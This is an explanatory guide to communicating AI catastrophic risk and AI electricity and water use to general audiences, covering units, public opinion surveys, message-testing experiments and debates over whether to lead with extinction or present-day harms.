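# Explaining AI risk and AI energy use to general audiences

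## Terms, units and kinds of evidence

Explaining AI risk and AI energy use to general audiences is a form of science communication. A speaker tells people without technical training what AI systems may become able to do, what harm they could cause and how much electricity and water they use, and then takes questions. Researchers have only recently begun to study how audiences respond, and most of what they have learned comes from surveys.

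At almost every such event, people ask "Will AI kill us?" and "Doesn't every question to a chatbot waste a bottle of water?" These questions need different kinds of answer. Nobody can look up or calculate whether AI will kill us, so the speaker has to give a judgment under uncertainty and explain the reasons for it. The water question needs a calculation, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

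Experts disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, drew on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. There is evidence relevant to all three, so one estimate can be better supported than another, but no measurement available today can settle which is right.

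Individual estimates of AI risk often differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three examples. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A speaker who lists these estimates as 10, 50 and 70 leaves out the time frames and conditions that listeners need to interpret them.

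*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, so a half-litre bottle would cover about 1,900 prompts. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a typical reply from its own assistant, or about 11 replies per bottle. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, Google counted only the water that cools its data centers, while Mistral also counted indirect uses. The companies also run different models, so the difference in scope may not explain the whole gap. On either figure, a typical prompt uses far less than a bottle. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, traces the claim that a single short prompt uses a whole bottle to a *Washington Post* article of September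 2024.

Readers can check such claims, including the reassuring ones, with simple arithmetic. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Downplays ChatGPT's Water Thirst With an Almond Claim* (2026) reported that the head of OpenAI had equated one almond with 38,000 ChatGPT queries, and objected that his own 2025 figure of 0.000085 gallons a query pointed to about 11,000. At that rate, 38,000 queries use about 3.2 gallons and 11,000 use a little under one, so the disagreement could be entirely about how much water it takes to grow an almond.

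### AI terms

A *large language model* is an AI system trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A *prompt* is one message typed to an AI system. Engineers use the word for any input, including images, but the energy and water figures that speakers quote usually cover one typed message and its reply.

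An *AI agent* works through a task in many steps, calling a model many times for one human request. A request to plan a trip, for example, may set off a long run of searches, comparisons and form-filling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. An agent's mistake may therefore be a deleted file or a payment, rather than a wrong sentence that a reader may catch. An energy figure for one prompt also does not apply to an agent request that triggers many model calls.

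*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it, and some definitions are stricter than others. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Neither definition requires consciousness, feelings or a robot body, though films may lead listeners to assume all three.

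*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A future in which everyone lives but people can never again decide what happens to them would count. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% for extinction and loss of control combined, so a speaker who presents that figure as the chance that everyone dies has misreported it.

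### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used, just as a car's speed is the rate at which it covers distance. Power is measured in kilowatts and energy in kilowatt-hours. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes mixing up the two as the most persistent confusion about these units, and this mistake can turn a true statement about AI into nonsense.

The watt is the unit of power, and energy is power multiplied by time. One watt used for one hour is one *watt-hour* (Wh). The US Energy Information Administration, in EIA's *Measuring electricity*, gives the example of a 40-watt lamp that burns for five hours:

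40 W × 5 h = 200 Wh

Compare a kettle that draws 2,000 watts and boils in three minutes, a twentieth of an hour:

2,000 W × 0.05 h = 100 Wh

A kettle can draw fifty times as much power as a lamp but use half as much energy, because it runs for a hundredth of the time. Most people own both, and comparing them explains the difference between power and energy faster than a definition does.

A *kilowatt-hour* (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill, is a thousand watt-hours. The watt-hour is a more convenient unit for single prompts. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organization Epoch AI, Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That would keep the 40-watt lamp lit for 54 seconds.

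For whole industries the usual unit is the *gigawatt* (GW), one billion watts. It measures power, the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, whether out of a power station or into a *data center*, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide demand in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. To compare a gigawatt with household electricity use, a speaker has to choose a period of time. One gigawatt sustained for a day is 24 million kWh. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so one gigawatt equals the use of roughly 830,000 homes.

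"The data center uses a gigawatt a day" therefore mixes up its units, like saying that a car drives sixty miles an hour a day. A headline figure in gigawatts is often a site's capacity, the most power it can draw. The energy the site uses in a year depends on how hard and how long its operator runs it.

### Framing, misconceptions and the aims of a talk

*Framing* is the choice of which aspect of a subject to present first and how to word it. The Google researchers compared the energy used by their median prompt with that used by nine seconds of television. A critic could start with the billions of prompts people send and arrive at a large total. Both can be accurate, but they leave an audience with different impressions. Framing is unavoidable because a talk has to start somewhere, and it misleads only when the chosen aspect is presented as the whole subject.

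A *misconception* is a belief that evidence shows to be false. The term does not cover values, or forecasts on which informed people differ. The belief that one ordinary chatbot question uses up a bottle of water is a misconception. The view that AI poses almost no risk of extinction is a forecast, and so is the view that the risk is 50%. Some AI researchers hold each view, so a speaker who "corrects" either one is only disagreeing with it. But "the experts agree that AI will kill us" is a misconception, because surveys show that they do not agree. Some questions mix fact and value. In "Doesn't every question waste a bottle of water?", the amount of water is a matter of fact, but "waste" is a judgment about whether the answer was worth the water, which no measurement can settle.

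What counts as success depends on what the speaker wants the talk to achieve, and there are three aims that people tend to run together:

- *Understanding*: listeners can state the facts correctly, explain how something works, or say what experts dispute and why.
- *Concern*: listeners are more worried, or think a bad outcome more likely.
- *Action*: listeners do something, such as writing to a representative, signing a petition or changing how they use AI.

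Understanding and concern can move in opposite directions. Someone who learns how little water a prompt takes understands more and will probably worry less, while someone who leaves a talk frightened may have misunderstood most of it. A person can also be worried about AI when a pollster raises it but hardly think about it otherwise, so a separate term, *salience*, describes how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI low among important problems. That ranking is more useful than the 60% for judging whether people will write to politicians.

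### Four kinds of study

An *opinion poll* puts the same questions to a sample of people at one time. It can describe what a population believes if the sample resembles that population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how three groups responded to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed, as did 93% of people who had come to hear a talk about AI and extinction and were asked before it began. Chance alone would shift a random sample of 1,001 by about three percentage points, which is too little to explain these gaps, but the groups also differed in who was asked and when.

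Polls rarely show much about what people understand, because most poll questions have no right answer. Someone who agrees that AI is dangerous may know a great deal about it or nothing. To measure knowledge, a pollster has to include questions that respondents can get wrong, such as whether a typical prompt uses more or less energy than boiling a kettle. Even then, the results show only how much respondents knew when they were asked, not what led to that level of knowledge.

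In a *survey experiment*, the researcher assigns people at random to different messages and then asks everyone the same questions. Suppose that 1,000 people take part, half reading a paragraph on AI's water use and half reading about something unrelated, and that 55% of the first half and 40% of the second then answer a factual question correctly. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in education, politics and everything else, so the researcher can attribute the 15-point difference to the paragraph. The 55% alone would not show that the paragraph taught anyone anything, since 40% answered correctly without reading it. If it includes factual questions, a survey experiment is the strongest of the four designs for finding out whether an explanation works. Its weakness is that participants typically read a short text alone on a screen and answer minutes later, so the result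 doesn't show what an audience would remember a month after a talk. The result also depends on what the comparison group read, because a message that works better than no message may still work less well than another message.

In a *pre/post survey*, the same people answer the same questions before and after an event, usually with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares ran one at Harvard in March 2026, around a short talk by Soares, a longer moderated conversation and audience questions. About 180 people attended, 129 completed the first survey, 113 completed the second, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. Studying a real event is a considerable advantage over showing people a paragraph on a screen, and the surveys were close enough together that outside news is unlikely to have caused any change. But the attendees had chosen to come, about half of them are missing from the matched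 results, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens humanity may feel pressure to raise their estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limitations. Their questions covered the probability of catastrophe, confidence in that estimate, the priority the issue deserves, and the respondent's background. None tested knowledge, so a rise on these measures is evidence about concern and certainty. The same design could measure learning if the organizers added a few factual questions to both surveys, although seeing a question beforehand may prompt people to listen for the answer.

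The last design is the forced-choice message test, which market researchers call *maximum difference scaling* or MaxDiff. People see a series of small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action. Each respondent answered 15 questions with four messages each, and so saw each message three or four times. Because respondents must choose, they cannot rate everything highly, as people tend to do on ordinary rating scales. The method therefore separates messages that would tie on a rating scale.

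The scores are relative, so a message could rank last of the 18 and still move people, or rank first without moving anyone. Everyone in the test saw messages, so it can't show how much any of them changed people's minds. Picking a message as compelling is also much easier than phoning a politician, so a high score doesn't show that people would act on the message. The method also doesn't test understanding or accuracy, because respondents can choose a message that they don't understand or that is false.

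## Finding out what the audience already believes

A speaker with forty minutes can explain perhaps three things properly, and the right three depend on what the listeners already think. Most speakers guess this from the questions they got at their last talk. The guess is unreliable because audiences differ so much, as Kestin and Soares found when they compared Harvard undergraduates with people who had come to a talk on AI and extinction.

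A speaker can't tell how much an audience knows about AI from how worried it seems. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their own knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 possible harms. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. But a study of chatbot users described below suggests that people rate their own knowledge of this subject inaccurately, so a speaker can find out what people know only by asking factual questions.

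National surveys can't replace asking the room, but they show which misunderstandings are common enough to prepare for.

### What people know

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of public knowledge, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, mainly for an experiment on political messages about AI. Before the experiment, they asked how large language models such as ChatGPT work and rewarded correct answers. The options were prediction techniques, a predefined set of rules, and a form of intelligence that replicates how the human brain works. In the control group of 3,304 people, 24% correctly chose prediction.

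If everyone had guessed at random, about 33% would have been right. A score below that means the wrong answers attracted people, so a speaker who explains how a chatbot works usually has to replace an idea the audience already holds. The brain option may have drawn some people who half remembered that engineers took loose inspiration from the brain when they designed artificial neural networks. The survey is two years old, and many more people have used chatbots since, though using one doesn't show people how it works.

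Battiston and colleagues also asked respondents how many industrial robots there are per 1,000 workers in their country. Only about 12% came within five of the right number. More than half guessed too high, which suggests that many people overestimate how far automation has gone.

On jobs, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 24% expected it to increase it. Answers were more mixed when people described the effects of AI and automation in their own words: 37% were pessimistic, 23% balanced and 11% optimistic, while the other 30% didn't know or gave an answer that fitted no category. The comparison is rough, because the two questions differed in scope and a language model sorted the written answers. Still, many people who will give a forecast when a pollster asks for one seem to have no settled view. A speaker who assumes that the 66% are firmly convinced will spend time arguing with people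 who were only guessing.

The evidence on energy is much thinner. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, surveyed 77 chatbot users in March and April 2025. About 52% called themselves well aware of the energy that language models use and another 43% somewhat aware, yet the paper reports that 88% misestimated it. Even a random sample of 77 could be off by about 11 percentage points, and this one was not random. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, LinkedIn and direct emails, and about two-thirds of the respondents were academics, educators, developers or engineers.

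The 88% figure may also overstate how many people were wrong. One question asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search. Thirty-seven people said it uses five times as much energy, 25 said ten times and six said twice, for a total of 68 people, or 88%. But by the paper's own figures a query uses nearly ten times as much, so the 25 who said ten times were about right. If the researchers got 88% by adding these groups together, the share who gave a wrong estimate on this question was really 61%, and another 6% said they didn't know.

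The other question asked how many prompts use as much energy as one full phone charge. The paper's answer is 30 to 40, but the options were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so nobody could answer correctly. Seventeen people chose 20, which slightly overstates the energy in a prompt. Forty-one chose 100 or more, which understates it, and five of those chose 10,000, which understates it several hundredfold. Most people in this technical group therefore thought a prompt uses less energy than it does. A speaker who prepares to rebut the bottle-of-water claim could face an audience with the opposite misconception.

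### What people think of AI's environmental effects

Public concern about AI's environmental effects has risen quickly. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 3,424 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 38% to 60%, so the youngest adults went from about average to the most concerned group in a year. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so chance can't account for changes of that size. The share who thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment rose from 33% to 47%.

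Opinion on data centers changed even faster. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, the second of which included 10,548 adults. The last column of the table below comes from Pew's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*, which gives the full January answers.

| Effect of data centers on | "Mostly bad", January 2026 | "Mostly bad", August 2026 | "Not sure", January 2026 |
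|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 27% |

The "not sure" column leaves out people who had never heard of data centers. In January they were another 25% of adults, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which defined a data center in one sentence before asking. Counting both groups, about 42% of adults had no view on the environmental effects and 52% had none on tax revenue.

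Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* that the share who had not heard of data centers had fallen to 12% by August. Among people who had heard of them, the share answering "mostly bad" on the environment rose from about 52% to about 61%. Had it stayed at 52%, wider awareness alone would have raised the national figure by nearly seven points. So a little under half of the 15-point national rise could have come from people forming a first opinion, and the rest from opinions growing harsher. People with a new opinion may be easier to reach with an explanation than people who have held theirs for years, though neither survey tested that.

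People who have heard more about data centers tend to view them more negatively. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* found that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers in January thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Coverage may have persuaded people, or worried people may have read more of it. People who have heard a lot don't necessarily know a lot, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that few people claimed to know much.

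Beliefs also vary by place. Half of rural residents called data centers bad for the environment in August, up from 32% in January, and companies plan to build most new ones in rural areas. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that people in at least 38 US jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the November 2026 elections. A speaker in one of those places will be addressing people who have just debated the issue for months.

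### What people think of AI risk and of AI developers

Three American polls from autumn 2026 are relevant to the fear of losing control of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported AP-NORC results showing that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

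None of these questions was about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about human survival, so the 73% is compatible with the surveys cited by Trippenbach and colleagues in which the public considers AI catastrophe unlikely. People can also easily agree that human control is important when the question doesn't mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac's question on regulation is a harder test because it included one, and 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

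Most people also worry more about humans misusing AI than about a rogue machine. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The top three of the 16 harms in the Clearer Thinking survey were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people misusing AI. A speaker who opens with loss of control is therefore starting with something that many listeners worry about less, and has to explain why a system might do damage that nobody asked for.

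The widest survey on trust was run by the Seismic Foundation in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, report that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Quinnipiac's American results were far more lopsided, with 74% having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% having some or a lot. The difference may reflect Quinnipiac's later date, its single country or its question about leaders rather than developers, since people may trust engineers more than chief executives. By either measure, a speaker who works for an AI company should expect doubt, and anyone who quotes a company's own figures should expect to be asked who measured them.

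The Seismic survey also found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. That may be out of date. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. But Gallup found that American attitudes to AI cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years. Poll results from 2024 may therefore no longer describe public opinion accurately.

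### False beliefs, forecasts and values

A speaker who knows what people believe still has to decide how to respond. It helps to ask what would settle the question. If someone could look up or measure the answer today, a wrong answer is a false belief. If the answer depends on future events, the statement is a forecast. If two people could agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree, they differ over values.

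| Statement | What it is | What the speaker can do |
|---|---|---|
| "A chatbot follows rules that programmers wrote." | False belief | Explain how a model learns to predict text |
| "One short chatbot message uses as much electricity as charging a phone." | False belief | Do the calculation: it takes dozens of messages |
| "AI will leave fewer jobs for people." | Open forecast | Give the evidence on each side |
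| "People will lose control of AI in my lifetime." | Open forecast | Explain why experts' estimates differ |
| "Companies should slow AI down, even if cures come later." | Value judgment | Set out what each choice costs |
| "Nobody should build a data center where the neighbors object." | Value judgment | Say who gains and who pays, and leave the choice to the listener |

Many statements combine a factual claim with a value judgment. "Data centers are bad for the environment" combines a measurable effect with a judgment about how much that effect matters, so Pew's 54% doesn't show how many people are right or wrong. "AI developers don't have our interests in mind" combines a claim about companies' conduct with a view of what they owe the public. The speaker can separate the parts of such a statement by asking "Which effect are you thinking of?" before answering. A listener may be objecting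 to noise from a nearby data center, which an explanation of electricity use wouldn't address.

### A five-question poll

This poll takes about two minutes:

1. How does a chatbot such as ChatGPT produce an answer? *It follows rules that programmers wrote / It copies the way a human brain works / It predicts text from patterns it learned in training / Not sure*
2. About how many short chatbot messages use as much electricity as charging a phone once? *Less than one / 1 to 9 / 10 to 99 / 100 to 999 / 1,000 or more / Not sure*
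3. How likely is it that people will permanently lose control of AI in the next 30 years? *Under 1% / 1% to 10% / 11% to 50% / Over 50% / No idea*
4. Which of these matters most to you? *Jobs / Children and relationships / Scams and false information / Losing control of AI / Electricity and water / None of these*
5. What have you heard about AI that you would most like to check? *(Write your answer.)*

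The first question adapts one from Battiston and colleagues but adds "Not sure" as an option, so the speaker shouldn't compare the result directly with their 24%. The second improves the phone question from Patkar and colleagues by offering ranges. The range from 10 to 99 includes both their answer of 30 to 40 messages and the answer of about 20 implied by Ostrovsky's higher estimate of 0.6 Wh per message. The third has no correct answer, but it specifies a time frame so that people are at least forecasting the same thing.

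The fourth question makes people choose between harms because they would report worrying about nearly all of them if the speaker asked for a rating of each. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one harm tended to worry about the rest, and 15 of the 16 harms averaged at least "somewhat concerned". The last question is meant to bring out beliefs that the speaker would not have thought to list.

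The organizer can send the poll with the registration email, or put it on a screen for people to answer by phone before the talk starts. The poll should be anonymous, not a show of hands, because people look at their neighbors. There is no sampling error if everyone in the room answers, but if only half do, they are probably the more interested half, and the speaker should allow for that. Speakers who plan to repeat the first two questions after the talk to see whether people learned anything should keep the answers off the screen until they reach them in the talk.

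Suppose 60 people at a public library answer. Twelve choose prediction on the first question. On the second, 33 think that fewer than ten messages use as much energy as a phone charge. On the third, 35 have no idea how likely a catastrophe is, and on the fourth, 28 choose electricity and water. This talk should begin with the energy in one message, because most of the audience has it wrong and nearly half care most about electricity and water. It should then turn to data centers, since a small figure per message doesn't address worries about a data center nearby. How a chatbot works comes next, and catastrophic risk comes last. People with no idea how likely a catastrophe is may adopt the first number they hear, so the speaker should show the range of expert estimates before giving any single one.

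Now suppose that 60 software engineers answer. Forty-eight choose prediction and 41 choose the right range for energy. On loss of control, 22 say under 1% and 19 say over 50%, and 31 pick it as the issue that matters most. The speaker can cut both explanations to one slide each and open with the split over loss of control. Neither side needs correcting, so the speaker should spend most of the time on the audience's differing expectations about future AI systems.

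## Choosing which risks to lead with

Nearly half of the imaginary library audience picked electricity and water as the issue that mattered most to them. A speaker whose main worry is human extinction could open with either extinction or electricity and water. Some AI risk campaigners say a speaker should state the danger of extinction plainly from the start, while others would begin with harms that listeners can already picture, such as lost jobs and damage to children. Both groups believe the danger of extinction is real, but they disagree about how listeners react to hearing about it. Experiments can partly settle that question.

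### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argued that there was room for someone to be candid, because other organizations were already offering a softened message, although many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. It added that audiences know when someone is manipulating them and have grown numb to it. The most important reason, it said, was probably that it was asking for so much. Politicians who worry only about how chatbots affect children have no reason to vote for a worldwide shutdown, and MIRI expects them to take such an enormous step only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death.

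MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, and it wants to reach the public partly because voters put pressure on policymakers. It accepted that being blunt might lead to fewer invitations in the short term, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the Harvard talk, took the argument further in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker and are more likely to treat the idea as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He also thinks that a mild demand undermines a grave warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that, in his account, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares argues that people who believed everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians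 treated the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

His evidence for bluntness comes mostly from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential people respond well to a blunt message, but not that a milder book would have done worse, because there was none to compare it with. The Harvard survey has the same gap, since no similar audience heard a talk that began with jobs.

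### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to rank AI higher among its political priorities, so that politicians feel pressure to regulate it. They argue that years of publicity about extinction risk have not created that pressure, and they suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. For example, a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a child but has no experience to compare with an AI takeover.

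Google searches offer some support for leading with present-day harms rather than extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement, but otherwise stayed very low. News coverage in August 2025 of a 16-year-old's suicide, which his family blamed on a chatbot, set off a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. But a death would probably attract more searches than a statement signed by experts, whatever the subject.

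Trippenbach and colleagues plan to start with present harms, such as those chatbots pose to children. They hope that concern about these harms will lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

The choice of which risks to lead with depends partly on what the campaigner wants governments to do. A campaign about risks to children could plausibly lead to mandatory safety tests, but it is much harder to see how it could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

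### What the message tests found

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their view in October 2025 with a forced-choice test that asked 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 messages on six themes. Jobs came first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

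Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could greatly lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, one message described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and people disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Three messages also can't represent every way of talking about extinction.

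A high score on such a test doesn't show that people understood a message or would act on it. The researchers' focus groups also gave some reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, all of which campaign on AI or help others do so. They were looking for messages that mobilize people, which may not be what a teacher or librarian planning a talk wants.

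A British trial also put extinction last, but it ranked jobs much lower. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized trial by the research group Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Rankings like these depend on which messages the researchers include. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental theme, so one couldn't have come first in their study.

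The post is a second-hand account by someone who favors starting with concrete harms. Its report that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years also needs caution, because Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60%. Social Change Lab was also interested in mobilizing people, as the title of its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, shows.

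### Does fear of death make people stop listening?

Of the three psychological reasons Trippenbach and colleagues give, the fear of death bears most directly on how a speaker should talk. They base it on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their worldview. On this account, a phrase such as "everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them dismiss the message. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI.

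Psychologists have studied frightening messages, or *fear appeals*, for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger and assured them that it would help.

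The evidence for terror management theory is mixed. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) found a moderate average effect across 277 experiments, but such averages come out too high if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment which had found that Americans who wrote about their own death became more defensive of their country. It didn't reproduce the result with 1,550 participants at 17 sites.

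So there is little reason to think that mentioning death makes an audience stop listening, but the research on fear appeals doesn't show that extinction is a good opening either. Fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do about the threat. A smoker can quit and a parent can vaccinate a child, but no one can protect a family from an AI catastrophe by changing a habit, so a talk on extinction can easily leave listeners with nothing to do. The speaker can partly fix this by suggesting an action, such as asking a representative to support a particular bill, and saying honestly how much it might help.

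Extinction messages may also score badly because people find them implausible or see nothing they can do about the risk. A better argument would help with the first problem and a clearer request with the second, whereas if the cause is fear of death, it would make more sense to avoid the subject.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, opening with extinction makes listeners care less about scams or biased hiring software.

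Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

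Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise in the third was smaller and could have been chance.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care much less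 about present harms.

That doesn't answer another version of the objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention, even if individuals go on worrying about both kinds of risk. Time in a presentation is also limited. Spending twenty minutes on extinction won't make listeners indifferent to scams, but it leaves less time to teach them about scams.

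### From agreement to a signature

Some experiments have also given people a real petition to sign. In the Social Change Lab trial, over a quarter of participants signed one for AI regulation, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In their experiment about jobs, Battiston and colleagues compared how many people said they would sign a petition with how many did. About 8,100 people read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician on what AI and automation would do to the economy, and the control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

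In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower these shares were among people who read each statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

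Like the message that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, the pessimistic statement is about a concrete threat to jobs. It persuaded more people that politicians should do something, but there was no evidence that it made more people willing to sign. The statement may have been less effective because it came from a politician, and a neighbor or a teacher might do better. Still, the result suggests that a message that wins support for regulation may not also win signatures.

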